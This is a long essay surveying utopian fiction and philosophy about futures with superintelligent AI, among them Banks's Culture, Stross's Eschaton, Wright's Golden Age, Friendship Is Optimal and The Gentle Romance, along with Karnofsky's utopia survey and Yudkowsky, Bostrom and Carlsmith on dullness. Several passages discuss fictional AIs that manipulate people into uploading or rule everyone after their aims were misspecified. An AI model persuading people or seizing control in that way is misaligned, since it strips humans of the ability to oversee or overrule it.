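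The people in Williams's novel are mostly bored or cruel, while many of the ponies in the second story are happier than they have ever been, and nobody in their game seems to be suffering. Some readers therefore see the second story as a success with an embarrassing theme. Others see a horror story about an AI whose makers got its aim very slightly wrong. Nobody in the game can ever change its rules, and readers who agree about what happens still disagree about whether contentment makes up for the loss of every other possible future.

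In Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) and *Iron Sunrise* (2004), an AI ruler called the Eschaton mostly leaves people alone. It emerges from computer networks in the twenty-first century and moves about nine-tenths of humanity to planets around other stars. It insists that it isn't a god, and its one important rule is that nobody may use time travel to interfere with the past from which it came. Otherwise people can set up any government they like, including very nasty ones. It tolerates a police state modelled on the nineteenth century until the state's leaders plan to break the rule, and then it sends secret agents, as the Minds do.

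The first novel also shows what sudden plenty might do to such a place. A travelling civilisation called the Festival drops telephones from the sky over one of the police state's colonies and offers people whatever they want in exchange for stories and information. Some ask for machines that can make anything. The local economy and government collapse almost immediately, and many people are killed or transformed. This discouraging account is one of the few detailed descriptions of post-scarcity arriving overnight.

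John C. Wright's *The Golden Age* (2002) is probably the closest to the Culture in structure, although its politics are nearly the opposite. Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* (2026) includes it alongside books that are mostly far more frightening. In Wright's distant future, people live indefinitely by storing copies of their minds, and superintelligences called Sophotechs advise them on almost everything. The Sophotechs respect property and won't rule. People use money, and some are extremely rich. There are few laws, but a private council called the Hortators can ask everyone to boycott a person whose behaviour it considers dangerous.

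When the hero insists on taking a starship out of the solar system, the council exiles him. Almost nobody will sell him food, speak to him or store the copy of his mind that makes him immortal. The exile shows why it matters that the Culture has no owners. If people depend on others for everything, a boycott can be as severe as a prison sentence, even without force. But humans in this society own property and sit on the council, so they seem to have more real power than people in the Culture. Wright says much less about why such capable machines would keep respecting human property.

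*Worth the Candle*, a serial by Alexander Wales that ended in 2021, has a god in place of a superintelligence. Its teenage hero gains complete power over the world and uses it to build a better one. One admirer summarised the rules for Karnofsky. People choose which kind of heaven to live in, all their physical needs are met, and everything requires consent. Anyone with violent urges can act them out on bodies that behave like people but have no experiences. The admirer called it the best fictional description of utopia they had read, because it made them feel they would enjoy living there. This utopia depends entirely on one young man's character, a problem much like the Culture's dependence on the Minds.

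### A transition inside one life

Most of these works begin long after the important changes, or make them happen in a day. Ngo, in *The Gentle Romance*, a story published in January 2025, follows one lonely man through all of them. Ngo had worked on AI at OpenAI and DeepMind, and he makes each step small enough to seem sensible:

1. The man starts using the AI assistant in his augmented-reality glasses because every other app is worse at understanding him.
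2. He trains a model to predict what he would think after more reflection. It sounds harsh, as he often is with himself, so he records kinder messages, and he becomes kinder to himself as a result.
3. A brain scanner shows him the fears behind his behaviour. He becomes more open with his friends, and at a writing event that he hosts for his book club he meets a woman called Elena and falls in love with her.
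4. An implant lets him run copies of parts of his mind and remember what they did, until his biological brain is only a small part of him.
5. He and Elena give up their bodies and later merge into a single person, who has three digital children and joins a hivemind.

At the end, the hivemind has to decide whether to settle the stars. Its members can't agree, so it temporarily splits to let each one choose. The man is alone in his own head for the first time in decades, and he looks back with love on the unhappy person he used to be.

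The story describes ordinary life unusually well, as well as how one person could get from the present to this future, but it has much less about power. The man's mind eventually occupies hundreds of computer chips, but readers never learn who owns them. Once he has no body to go back to, whoever runs the machines could switch him off or edit him. Billions of other people keep their bodies or remain individuals, and the story doesn't explain how they and the hiveminds settle disputes. Alignment has evidently succeeded, since the AI assistant is right about nearly everything and never seems to want anything for itself.

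Readers disagreed about the story on the website of its publisher, Asimov Press. One called it beautiful, and another thanked it for a hopeful message. A third found it "pretty horrific", and a fourth thought humanity had died out in it without noticing. Every step is voluntary, so people who dislike the ending have to decide which step the man should have refused. One reader elsewhere wondered which of the two lovers had spiritually died when they merged, and compared them to forest trees that strangle each other as they grow. Ngo replied that trees do this because they aren't intelligent enough to cooperate. He believes people could gain enormously from merging if they were careful and skilful, and he wanted to show AI providing most of the skill.

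The story gave its name to a collection of 22 stories published in December 2025, according to NetGalley (2025). The technology writer Kevin Kelly said he found more insights per page in it than in any book he had read in a long time. Barker quoted this praise in his review, also titled *The Gentle Romance*, and then admitted he hadn't understood a single story.

The film *Her* (2013) is a gentler example. One of Karnofsky's readers, Kenny Easwaran, pointed out that it has only as much suffering as a normal romantic comedy. A man with a pleasant job gets over his divorce and falls in love with his AI operating system. Los Angeles has clean air, affordable flats and a train to the beach. But the AIs grow far beyond human beings and leave them at the end, so the film doesn't have to show people and superintelligences living together for long.

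### The answers side by side

| Work | Superintelligences | Ordinary life | Who holds power | How the world got there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Culture (1987–2012) | Yes, millions | Yes, most directly in Banks's essay | The Minds, who usually respect votes | Banks explains the break from planets but not the kindness of the Minds |
| *Andromeda* (1957) | No | Yes | Councils of specialists | World communism wins |
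| *Star Trek* (from 1966) | Rare and often hostile | Some, but mostly officers at work | An elected government | A world war, then friendly aliens |
| *The Dispossessed* (1974) | No | Yes, in great detail | Officially nobody, in practice colleagues and neighbours | Governments give rebels a moon |
| *Diaspora* (1997) | Only very fast human-like minds | Yes | Each polis follows its charter, and citizens can move | People upload themselves over centuries |
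| *The Golden Age* (2002) | Yes, many | Yes, mainly among the rich | Property owners, courts and organisers of boycotts | Thousands of years of history, mostly in the background |
| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2002) | Yes, one | Mostly its extremes | The AI | One programmer's computer learns to control matter |
| The Eschaton novels (2003–2004) | Yes, one above all | Some | Many human governments under one AI's veto | The AI scatters humanity across the stars |
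| *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012) | Yes, one | Yes | The AI | A games company's AI persuades people to upload |
| *Terra Ignota* (2016–2021) | No | Yes | Seven voluntary nations and their secret assassins | Fast cars and religious wars end the old states |
| *Worth the Candle*, epilogue (2021) | A human with the powers of a god | Yes | The god, within rules about consent | The hero completes his quest |
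| *The Gentle Romance* (2025) | Yes, and people grow into them | Yes | Hardly shown | Small voluntary steps in one man's life |

Hopeful works don't seem to be scarce, and most of them show how people live. Hopeful works with superintelligences are much harder to find. Five of the eleven rivals clearly have superintelligences, but two of those five put a single AI in charge of everyone, in a world that many readers would hate. The Eschaton novels have many human societies, but few that readers would choose to live in. The other two are *The Golden Age*, in which some people are exiled, and *The Gentle Romance*, a short story about one man. Neither describes its society as broadly as Banks described the Culture.

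As the last column shows, novelists usually say how the transition happened, although *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* found that most positive visions lack such an account. But the novelists rely on aliens, a spare moon or a lucky discovery, which nobody could use as a plan. In two of the stories, a programmer chooses an AI's aims, and both times the instructions turn out to cover far more than anyone expected. None of the eleven shows people working out how to make a superintelligence reliably kind.

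Another gap is that hardly any of these societies let humans overrule a superintelligence. Wright comes nearest, but even his humans rely on the machines' respect for the law. The other authors leave superintelligences out, put one in charge or turn people into them. Other novelists haven't found a way round the objections to the Culture either, which fits the conclusion that those objections apply to almost any society of its kind.

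### Whether there is a shortage at all

In 2026, a contributor to an online forum wrote that people seem unable to picture utopia, and that tens of thousands of earlier stories had already tried to. Someone disagreed, replying that plenty of detailed utopias exist, and cited dozens or perhaps hundreds of essays in a newsletter called The Elysian and a series of more than seventy posts by Max Harms, a novelist who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute, which now works on the dangers of AI.

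Other writers are also producing fiction about good futures. *Frequently Asked Questions* introduces Vekllei, an imaginary Atlantic country without money, where things are meant to get dirty and fall apart as they would in real life. Patron Hunt, a directory of projects that take donations, describes *Utopia*, a science fiction magazine founded in 2019 for stories set in futures "we might want to live in". The magazine comes out every other month.

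But much of this work isn't about superintelligence, and some of the people producing it also believe that utopian fiction is scarce. The Elysian's author complained in *What if I write a fantasy series in public?* that "all of our novels are dystopian now", and gave this as a reason to write a utopian one.

Most of this fiction also has very few readers. After a year of publishing an earlier novel in instalments, The Elysian had 6,066 subscribers, 262 of whom paid. That is a good audience for one writer but tiny compared with *Star Trek*'s. Harms sent *Red Heart*, a novel about a nearly superhuman Chinese AI, to literary agents in 2025. Few were interested, and one guessed that it might reach shops in 2027 at the earliest, so he published it himself and now depends on readers to recommend it. *Red Heart* isn't a utopia, but a serial utopia would probably have at least as much trouble finding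 a publisher.

The length of some of these works also discourages readers. *Worth the Candle* describes its heaven in the last eight of its 254 chapters. Karnofsky was looking for good utopias and had heard people rave about this one, but he hadn't read it because it was so long. Yudkowsky's main story about a visitor from dath ilan runs to more than a million words, while a newcomer to the Culture can read *The Player of Games* in a weekend.

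The shortage is real but narrower than people often claim. Fiction has many good societies, including a few with superintelligences that are good or arguably good, but the Culture is the only one of those few that a large audience knows. Its reputation therefore depends more on habit than its early start suggests. If Wright had more readers, people might argue about the boycotts in his work as often as they argue about the Culture's Minds.

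More readers wouldn't lead to more agreement, though. The person who defended the existing utopias also thought that no concrete description would please everybody. *The Gentle Romance* was written by a respected author, was free to read online and had very little competition, but its readers still disagreed about whether it had a happy ending.

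## Why good futures are hard to describe attractively

Writers of utopias had trouble pleasing readers long before anyone imagined a superintelligence. In *Can Socialists Be Happy?* (1943), published in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* under the name John Freeman, George Orwell claims that every attempt to describe permanent happiness has failed.

Orwell's best-known example is H. G. Wells, whose ideal worlds have no war, dirt, disease or overwork. Orwell agrees that everyone wants to get rid of these things, but he doubts that anyone wants to live in the hygienic garden suburb that remains. He has the same complaint about Jonathan Swift, who attacked human society brilliantly in the earlier parts of *Gulliver's Travels* and then tried to describe creatures he admired. Swift's wise horses never quarrel, avoid strong affection and seem fairly glad to die. Descriptions of heaven have the same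 problem. Preachers can terrify people with detailed pictures of hell, but they describe heaven with little more than gold, hymns and words like "bliss".

Orwell thinks Charles Dickens is almost the only modern writer who makes happiness convincing. The Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* are a poor family who for once have enough to eat, and their happiness is believable because Christmas comes only once a year. He infers that people can describe happiness, and perhaps imagine it, only as relief from effort or pain. Medieval songs about spring were cheerful because the singers had just spent months in smoky huts eating salt pork. A permanent utopia removes the hardship, and so there is no relief to describe. Orwell compares the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists of not having toothache.

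But a man whose toothache has gone is better off, even if he soon stops noticing, and nobody would advise him to get it back. So the argument explains why a good society is dull to read about, but it gives no reason to avoid living in one. Orwell didn't want to keep the misery either. He concluded that socialists should aim at human brotherhood instead of happiness, and that trying to foresee the details only confused matters. In the middle of a world war, people could want peace without being able to say what a peaceful world would be like. Believers have also given up a great deal to reach heaven, despite dull descriptions of it, which suggests that an unattractive description needn't ruin a goal.

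### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky accepts Orwell's complaint, which he calls dullness, but he thinks utopias also sound homogeneous and alien.

He explains the dullness mostly through relationships. People become friends by getting through difficulties together, and a lot of humour makes fun of somebody, so a reader who imagines a world without trouble may feel that the friendships have gone too. Utopias seem homogeneous because a writer can show only a few ways of life, each of which appeals to a small part of the population, and readers tend to assume that everyone has to live like that. They seem alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list, so any invented world feels as if something is missing.

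*Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, has all these problems. In its community, people work about four hours a day, earn extra leisure by doing unpopular jobs, and spend the rest of their time on art, chess, tennis and so on. Karnofsky read an encyclopedia's summary of the book and found that nearly every sentence described an improvement on most people's lives. Yet he pictured fake smiles, and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it was all for. Further details made the picture worse, including communal child-rearing, counsellors who supervise behaviour, and a ban on thanking anyone personally. The ban would hardly hurt anyone, but it is probably the creepiest detail in the summary.

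Karnofsky thinks Aldous Huxley exploited the same reactions in *Brave New World* (1932). Huxley's characters live in peace and plenty, and they loudly insist that everything is wonderful. They have also abolished families, monogamy and nearly every unpleasant emotion. One young man recalls with horror that he once had to wait almost four weeks for a girl he wanted. An outsider called the Savage eventually claims the right to unhappiness, disease, hunger and fear. Karnofsky suspects that turning a utopia into a dystopia is easy because a detailed description already makes people worry about dullness and conformity, which Huxley only had to exaggerate.

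This is a bit unfair to Huxley. The government in his novel deliberately stunts embryos to produce a caste of menial workers, and most people would object to that however it was described. Many other features of his society would be much less sinister if people could refuse them. Some people might enjoy a life of casual affairs and mood-altering drugs, and Banks offers both in the Culture without disturbing most readers in the same way.

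Karnofsky concludes from these cases that writers face a dilemma. If they keep the description abstract and emphasise choice, as the philosopher Robert Nozick did with a framework for many voluntary communities, readers have little to picture and don't get excited. If they describe daily life, readers will find it dull, uniform or strange. Banks partly avoids this problem by describing what people in the Culture can do more than what they do each day. A reader uninterested in drug glands can imagine living there and never using them.

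### What happened when Karnofsky asked people

Karnofsky also tried to measure how people react to utopias. He told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2018) that he wanted to attend the Society for Utopian Studies conference and had to submit a paper to get in. So he collected several utopias from literature, wrote some of his own to suit different political tastes, and asked several hundred people online to rate them all. As far as he knew, nobody had done this before.

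Every world averaged below 4 on a five-point scale. People agreed much more about single properties of an ideal world. "No one goes hungry", the absence of violent conflict, and the absence of discrimination by race or gender each scored at least 4.5. Healthy lives of 100 or 1,000 years were also fairly popular.

In the highest-scoring world, people could buy, sell and do whatever they liked unless it interfered with somebody else's life. Everyone could also afford whatever they wanted, and had strong friendships and enjoyable things to do. A version without the wealth and happiness still came third, so freedom seems to have been popular in its own right, although the rest of the top five all included material abundance. A world in which a wise and just government took care of everyone scored lowest. Karnofsky hadn't expected this, because his respondents were so left-wing that he thought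 they would have favored Hillary Clinton over her opponent by 50 or 60 points.

Karnofsky found a possible explanation at the conference, where people told him that any world described too specifically feels totalitarian. If a writer says what people do all day, readers ask what happens to someone who wants to do something else. But offering a choice didn't always help. He showed some respondents a world where people had many lovers, others a world of faithful couples, and others a world where everyone could choose between the two. None of the three worlds scored well.

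Arithmetic may partly explain the gap between whole worlds and single properties. Suppose a description makes ten claims, and each one pleases 90% of readers, independently of the others. Only 0.9¹⁰ of readers, or about 35%, will like all ten. With twenty claims, it is 12%. If one disagreeable detail is enough to spoil a world, longer descriptions will appeal to fewer people even when every detail is popular. The questions were also different. Someone can agree that nobody would go hungry in an ideal world without saying how much they would like to live in any particular place.

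Averages can also hide a lot of enthusiasm. A world that half the respondents rate 5 and the other half rate 2 averages 3.5, and so does a world that everyone finds fairly pleasant. The first might be an excellent goal for the people who love it, provided the others can live elsewhere. The survey is good evidence that a short description won't please nearly everyone, especially since people with similar politics should agree more easily. It is much weaker evidence about other countries or about how people would react to a whole novel, and no evidence about whether they would be happy once they lived there. Karnofsky wrote the freedom and government worlds, so his wording may have affected their ranking, though he doubted it.

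Later research suggests that people's ideals fall into a few broad types. *Profiles of an Ideal Society* (2023) found that most participants in Australia, China, Britain and the United States had one of four kinds of utopia in mind: green but modern, primitive, futuristic or religious. The four appeared across cultures, though they were not equally common in each country. A writer therefore has only a few main kinds of ideal to consider, but someone who wants to live without modern technology and someone who wants much more of it can't both get their way in the same town.

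Futuristic utopias can seem less warm than everyday life. Fernando and colleagues asked one group of people to imagine a city with clean energy, plenty of nature and just enough for everyone. A second group imagined a city where robots and advanced computers met almost every human need, and a third described an ordinary day in their own lives. On a seven-point scale, the green city averaged 5.02 and the robot city 4.50, a difference small enough to be chance in a study of 124 people. Opinions of the robot city varied widely, but people thought it would be less warm than their current lives.

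People who liked the green city were keener to change society and more likely to give some of a one-dollar bonus to an environmental charity, but even those who liked the robot city were no keener to change society. A possible reason is that participants in a second experiment, with 288 people, thought ordinary people could help bring about the green city but were more doubtful about the robot one. A picture of life with superintelligence may therefore not motivate the public, because a reader could love the picture and still see no way to help bring it about.

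The same paper cites an international study in which the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and others asked people how much of various good things an ideal life or society would contain. The answers clustered at 70% to 80% of the maximum, even for things like health, freedom and happiness. If most people don't want the maximum, a writer who removes every fault from a society may make it less attractive.

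### Plots, clever machines and distance

Banks set his novels at the edges of the Culture because he thought trillions of happy people would be boring to read about. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, suggested that fiction in general has this problem. Nobody can write a book about a world with no conflict, so fictional utopias always turn out to have a flaw, and readers learn to expect one.

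Karnofsky replied by citing Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, an 1888 novel about a man from Boston who wakes up in the year 2000. Little happens except that people show him around and explain how well everything works. The book was a huge success, and readers founded societies to promote its ideals. Karnofsky thinks it sounds boring and wouldn't sell today, but readers in 1888 clearly didn't need conflict. The strikes and slums around them may have supplied the contrast that Orwell thought happiness needed.

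The need for conflict also can't explain why people dislike a one-paragraph description in a survey, which has no plot. Even a plot doesn't have to involve enemies. Le Guin got a great novel out of a jealous colleague and a famine, and Banks could have written a comedy about the concert tickets. The need for conflict does explain why the Culture novels spend so much time outside the Culture. These settings also make the Culture more appealing by contrast. After a few chapters in the Empire of Azad, a party on an Orbital looks much more attractive than it did at the start. Dickens used the same kind of contrast to make the Cratchits' dinner appealing.

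Stories about superintelligence are especially difficult because an author can't come up with ideas that only a much cleverer being could have. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who later popularised the idea of a technological singularity, once proposed a story about a human with greatly increased intelligence. His editor, John W. Campbell, told him that nobody could write it.

Authors can get round this by spending a week on a reply that a character gives in a second, or by deciding how a scheme will end and working backwards. Special Circumstances looks brilliant in *The Player of Games* because Banks arranged for its plan to work. But these tricks don't help with a question that the author can't answer, such as how a Mind would satisfy two religious groups that claim the same holy site. A novelist can only write that the Mind found a fair solution and move on, so the description becomes vague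 where a reader most needs detail. This limits what anyone can write about the Minds, but it can't explain why *Walden Two* sounds unpleasant, since nobody in that book is superhuman.

Good futures are also hard to describe attractively because they are so far from the present. Karnofsky thinks people can easily picture one improvement at a time, but not a world that is many improvements away. If someone had described the present to people a thousand years ago, most would probably have thought it a horrible dystopia. One contributor to a 2026 forum discussion guessed that more development separates us from a very good world than from the Big Bang. Such a world would also still be changing, so any fixed picture of it would be wrong.

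Sex is a useful test because the world has taken a few of the steps that Huxley feared. Many people now treat sex nearly as casually as his characters do, but those who want to be monogamous still can be. Karnofsky thinks the change has been good on the whole. He concludes that a change sounds worst when readers imagine everybody making it at once. In practice, different people make different choices, and they have time to see how those choices turn out.

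Still, someone could use this argument to excuse any future. People may recoil from a world because it is unfamiliar or because it is bad, and the two reactions are hard to tell apart. It might help to ask whether people would accept each step as it came. The hero of *The Gentle Romance* accepts each step, but some readers were horrified by where he ended up, and they could reply that people also get used to terrible things gradually.

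### The child in the basement

Many readers also suspect that a perfect society must be hiding a victim. The most famous example is Le Guin's short story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), about a summer festival in a happy city by the sea. The narrator is vague about the details and invites readers to add whatever they would enjoy, including technology and drugs. Then the narrator asks whether they believe in the city, assumes they don't, and adds that the citizens keep a child locked in a filthy basement room. Their happiness depends on its misery, and nobody may say even a kind word to it. Everyone knows about the child, and most people accept the bargain, but a few leave the city and never come back.

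People usually read Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" as a moral problem about whether the happiness of thousands could justify torturing one child. On another reading, Le Guin is teasing her readers for refusing to believe in the city without the child. Before the child appears, the narrator complains that we have a bad habit of considering happiness rather stupid, and afterwards asks whether the citizens aren't more credible now. Several people had published this interpretation by spring 2026.

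Both readings have some merit, and the suspicion isn't foolish. Many comfortable people in the past depended on slaves or servants, and some of the worst governments promised paradise and then killed whoever seemed to be in the way. In the 2026 forum discussion, one person argued that people have an ingrained tendency to reject anything that looks too good to be true, and that many who preached an imminent utopia did have bad intentions. Rejecting such promises is sensible when the person making them wants power or money.

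The suspicion that a good society must have a hidden victim works less well as an objection to a particular description, unless the critic can say who the victim is. Banks gave the Culture's unpleasant work to machines that can't suffer, so a critic has to look for victims elsewhere, perhaps among the Chelgrians who died in a civil war that Contact helped to cause. Ada Palmer's *Terra Ignota* does have victims, because secret assassinations keep the peace. But if a critic assumes that every good society has a hidden victim simply because it's good, no evidence could show otherwise. Carlsmith (2021), in *Actually possible*, an essay on how good the future could be, remarks that Omelas doesn't sound so bad without the child.

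### Four doors

In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky tries to avoid his own dilemma by offering a range of worlds. The first is today's world without cancer. This is hardly inspiring, but almost nobody could object to it, and readers can then remove whatever else they consider plainly bad. At the other extreme, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time. He expects most people to hate this world, and includes it to show where the range ends.

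He then imagines a waiting room with four doors, each leading to a separate world:

1. The present world, without things like disease, hunger, violence and racism.
2. Constant pleasure, or perhaps constant enlightened calm.
3. A world in which nobody has to work to live, and people compete to make wonderful art, games and scientific discoveries. It still has careers, inequality, jealousy and disappointment.
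4. The same world as behind the third door, except that nearly everyone has become much calmer and kinder, through meditation or something like it.

One work of art behind the third door is a "song" that begins with about 50 years of a simulated life. The listener falls in love, marries, and is mostly happy for 25 years before the marriage slowly fails. Soon after the divorce, the listener walks into a bar where a band is playing a tune that suits the moment perfectly, and then it ends.

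Each person in the waiting room chooses a door to one of four worlds and a rule for reconsidering that choice. One person might always remember that they can return to the waiting room, while another might forget about it for ten years before getting the option to leave. People live long enough to try each world twice, for 60 or 70 years each time, or roughly 500 years in total. Anyone can also design a new world and add a door to it. Karnofsky finds this arrangement fairly satisfying, although he wouldn't say that of any of the four worlds alone.

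The doors deal well with homogeneity, because nobody has to live in somebody else's utopia. They also make the alien worlds less frightening, since readers can decide how far from the present they want to go. But a person who could leave at any moment isn't really facing the struggles of the present world, and Yudkowsky has argued that an easy way out can spoil a challenge even for people who never take it. People can avoid this problem by choosing to forget the exit, but Karnofsky specifies that those who remember the waiting room can't reliably convince those who forgot it. Something must therefore control what billions of people can find out, and he doesn't say what that is or who could overrule it.

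The first door also has a more ordinary difficulty. The present world needs people to clean sewers and work night shifts, and too few of them might stay if they could walk through the third door instead.

Karnofsky thinks people will improve the world through many small decisions, and that this works much better than inventing utopias and arguing about them, so he doesn't want anyone to build the waiting room. He wants to convince readers that some world would satisfy them, even if nobody can describe it well yet.

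### After the emergencies are over

The most thorough treatment of dullness is Yudkowsky's *Fun Theory*, the series that includes his criticism of the Culture. He asks how much fun the universe could contain and whether people would ever run out of it. According to the reference entry *Fun theory*, the worry is about people whose improved minds have exhausted every challenge, and the theory is an attempt to find ways to keep them curious and fond of learning.

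Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses the series into advice for authors and futurists. He begins by telling them to picture a typical day for someone who has had time to get used to utopia. A tired and hungry peasant would be delighted to hear that he'll never have to work again and that the streets are paved with gold, but two months later he might be bored. This is close to Orwell's point about relief, but Yudkowsky treats it as a design problem with solutions.

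Several of the solutions come from games. Making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, so he would remove the drudgery from life and leave room for harder and more interesting challenges. He thinks people should keep encountering new things and become clever enough to understand them, though not so fast that they lose track of who they are. They should do things by their own strength and live with real consequences. He also wants them to belong to groups small enough for one person to matter, because it's hard to feel important as one of billions.

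In the 2026 forum discussion, a commenter made a similar point by imagining a utopia for cars, with endless car washes with soft brushes and a few roads that are fun to drive on. This seems like a poor use of the universe, but it is hard to say what would be better for a car. The commenter reasoned that people, like cars, are machines for doing things, so a world that only makes them comfortable leaves out most of what they are for.

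Yudkowsky's list can help a writer see why a utopia feels lifeless. A city where people have nothing left to learn fails it, as does a heaven where they only sing. In another essay in the series, he argues that people from the past would find parts of the present shocking, even where life has improved, so a believable utopia should scare us a little. That may be realistic, but it doesn't make the description more attractive. The list also reflects the tastes of someone who loves difficult problems. Plenty of people would be happy with a garden, a few friends and no continuous improvement, and his rules don't cover how they would live beside neighbours who are turning into Minds.

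### Pointing past what anyone can picture

Carlsmith is less bothered than Orwell or Karnofsky by whether utopias sound appealing, but he worries that they are too small. He distinguishes concrete utopias, which describe life in specific and familiar terms, from sublime ones, which emphasise how far the future would exceed our understanding. One of his friends hopes to spend the future sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games. Carlsmith compares such hopes to a joke by Bostrom, in which great apes discuss whether to evolve into humans and list plenty of bananas among the advantages. Humans do have plenty of bananas, but the apes miss nearly everything that matters about being human.

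Sublime utopias avoid this mistake, but they easily become empty, which is Karnofsky's dilemma on a larger scale. A heaven where people see their families again means something to most of us, whereas eternal union with God in perfect love is harder to get excited about. Similarly, a hell of separation from God sounds much less frightening than a hell of torture.

Carlsmith's way out is to start from the best moments people have already had and imagine going much further in the same direction. His argument goes roughly like this:

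1. Some moments of love, beauty or joy are far better than ordinary life, and people forget how good they were once they fade.
2. These moments happened, so life can be at least that good.
3. They depend on what happens in a brain, and small differences in brain chemistry or structure can make an enormous difference to experience.
4. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and is nowhere near any physical limit.
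5. So much better experiences are probably possible, and we would recognise them as more of what we loved in the first place.

The first four steps are hard to dispute, but the fifth depends on what people value. Carlsmith admits that it could fail if human values are small, so that we can't care about anything much deeper or more intense than what we already have. The finding that people's ideals stop at 70% to 80% of the maximum may be weak evidence of such a limit, though people may not be good judges of how much they would want of something they have never felt. Orwell might add that the best moments are precious because they are rare. Carlsmith would presumably answer that this is a fact about our present brains, which could change.

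He thinks Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" is the best example of a sublime utopia, and prefers the 2008 version to the 2020 revision. In the letter, one of the reader's possible future selves tries to explain what life is like and keeps failing to find the words. The future self asks the reader to remember their best moment and treat it as evidence that a higher kind of life is possible, then urges humanity to live longer, improve its mind and increase its well-being.

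The letter barely describes a society, so nobody can complain that its inhabitants have to share a lifestyle or give up thanking each other. It is moving, at least for readers who have had moments like those it describes, but it would fit almost any happy future. The AI in *Friendship Is Optimal* could send the same letter to people who hadn't yet agreed to become ponies, and most of it would be true.

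Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) takes the opposite approach and examines the problem of dullness at great length. The book is written mostly as a week of lectures by a fictional version of Bostrom, with students who interrupt and homework that includes a fable about a fox. He assumes a "solved world", in which technology has reached its limits and people have also dealt with the political problems. People would then have a bigger problem than losing their jobs, because most leisure would become pointless too. They wouldn't need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their heads. Robots might even be better at looking after children.

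He then looks for what would be left. He starts with pleasure, which he thinks philosophers dismiss too quickly, since there is a lot that's good about a world full of people who love being alive. People could also have rich experiences of beauty and understanding, and do things for their own sake. They could give themselves purposes, as people do when they take up a game and start caring about winning. Some purposes might also survive without anyone inventing them. For example, if a woman's grandfather wanted her to carry on a family tradition herself, having a robot do it wouldn't honour his wish.

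That last example is one of the better replies to Yudkowsky's claim that people need to be needed, because no Mind could take over the granddaughter's role, however clever it was. It is also very ordinary, which makes utopia feel less alien. But Bostrom assumes that politics has already gone well, so *Deep Utopia* explains a great deal about what might motivate people and very little about who would be in charge.

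## Why people who study AI's long-term effects rarely describe a destination

Unlike Bostrom, most people who study the long-term effects of AI write about risks or the next few years, and stop before describing the kind of future a novelist might. The difficulty of writing an attractive utopia can't fully explain this, because researchers often publish work that isn't meant to be read for pleasure. Some of their other reasons come from timing and career circumstances, and more time or money would remove them. Others are reasons of principle, which would still apply to a well-funded researcher with decades to spare and Banks's skill as a writer.

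### Accidents of timing and career

Laine and Hinder give several reasons why the field's early hopes for AI shrank. Many researchers came to see extinction as likely and concentrated on preventing it. People who worked on policy avoided anything that sounded like science fiction because they wanted to look less weird. Better AI systems also gave researchers concrete experiments to run, which drew attention away from visions of the future.

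Urgency affects even people who go looking for a vision of a good future. In *Envision paradise in the face of catastrophe*, Wehner (2025) recalls reading about better futures for a course on AI strategy and struggling to engage with them because avoiding disaster seemed so much more important. Wehner eventually decided that people can't steer towards a good outcome without thinking about the goal.

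Others are content to decide on the goal later. In a reply to *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a 2025 summary of a paper by MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, someone who works on alignment said the answer probably wouldn't change what they did. They would still try to solve alignment and get the resulting AI into the hands of well-intentioned people, who could then work out what a good future was. The same person also sketched a universe full of simulated minds in fantasy worlds, but scolded themselves for indulging in this and returned to work.

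This division of labour is sensible if somebody also describes what a good society would look like. Urgency explains why most researchers work on other problems, but a handful of people writing about good societies would hardly slow down alignment work.

People also avoid describing a destination because it might look strange. *AI 2040* keeps the question of how to divide up galaxies out of its main text for this reason. That is probably a good tactic for a single document, but when everybody does it, policymakers hear a great deal about what could go wrong and almost nothing about the good future that caution is meant to secure.

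Describing a destination isn't the main work of any academic discipline either. Karnofsky hoped to find social scientists working out which arrangements might suit a much richer society. Instead he found utopian studies, which grew out of literary criticism and draws mostly on fiction. Most people at its conference were literary scholars who had written a paper or two on the subject, and a common reason for attending was that it was nearby. Karnofsky suspected that people found his opinion survey goofy, and he concedes that it may have been. But economists have produced a large literature on auctions, and he thinks it's reasonable to ask for a few dozen papers on where society should be going.

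His account is one visitor's impression of a small conference, and literary scholars have no duty to design societies. Still, the account helps explain why a researcher who describes a good future will find few colleagues able to check it. Even a small effort can mislead people when so little work of this kind exists. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud worried that the 2025 workshop he helped to organise would give the impression that experts were calmly handling the situation.

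### Disasters are easier to agree on

People want different futures, and more time and money wouldn't change that. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* starts from the observation that nearly all moral views count extinction and mass suffering as bad, whereas a good future requires choices on which people differ. The philosopher Karl Popper had already suggested a reason in *Utopia and Violence* (1948). People who suffer from poverty, war or disease can describe them to everybody else, while ideal societies exist only in the dreams of poets and prophets, who can proclaim them but can't offer much to discuss. Karnofsky's survey results fit this explanation, since several of the most popular features of an ideal world were the absence of an evil, such as hunger or violence.

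The agreement is narrower than it looks, though. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) lists what various moral views would regard as the great catastrophe of the present day. For opponents of abortion, it is more than 70 million abortions a year. For socialists it is capitalism, for environmentalists the destruction of ecosystems, and for many religious believers the fact that most people follow the wrong faith. A few writers even think humanity should hand the future over to AI successors, and the survey omits their vision because people disagree so sharply about whether it is a positive one.

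Shared fears can therefore hold a coalition together long enough to avoid a few extreme outcomes. Its members may then discover that they wanted to survive for quite different reasons.

### Blueprints and violence

Popper also thought that trying to build an ideal society leads to violence. He begins with the plausible argument that an action is rational if it serves some goal, so a rational politician should first decide what the ideal society would be and then work out how to get there. But science can't choose between goals, so people who want different ideal societies disagree in roughly the way followers of different religions do. Someone who has committed to one ideal must convert the others or crush them.

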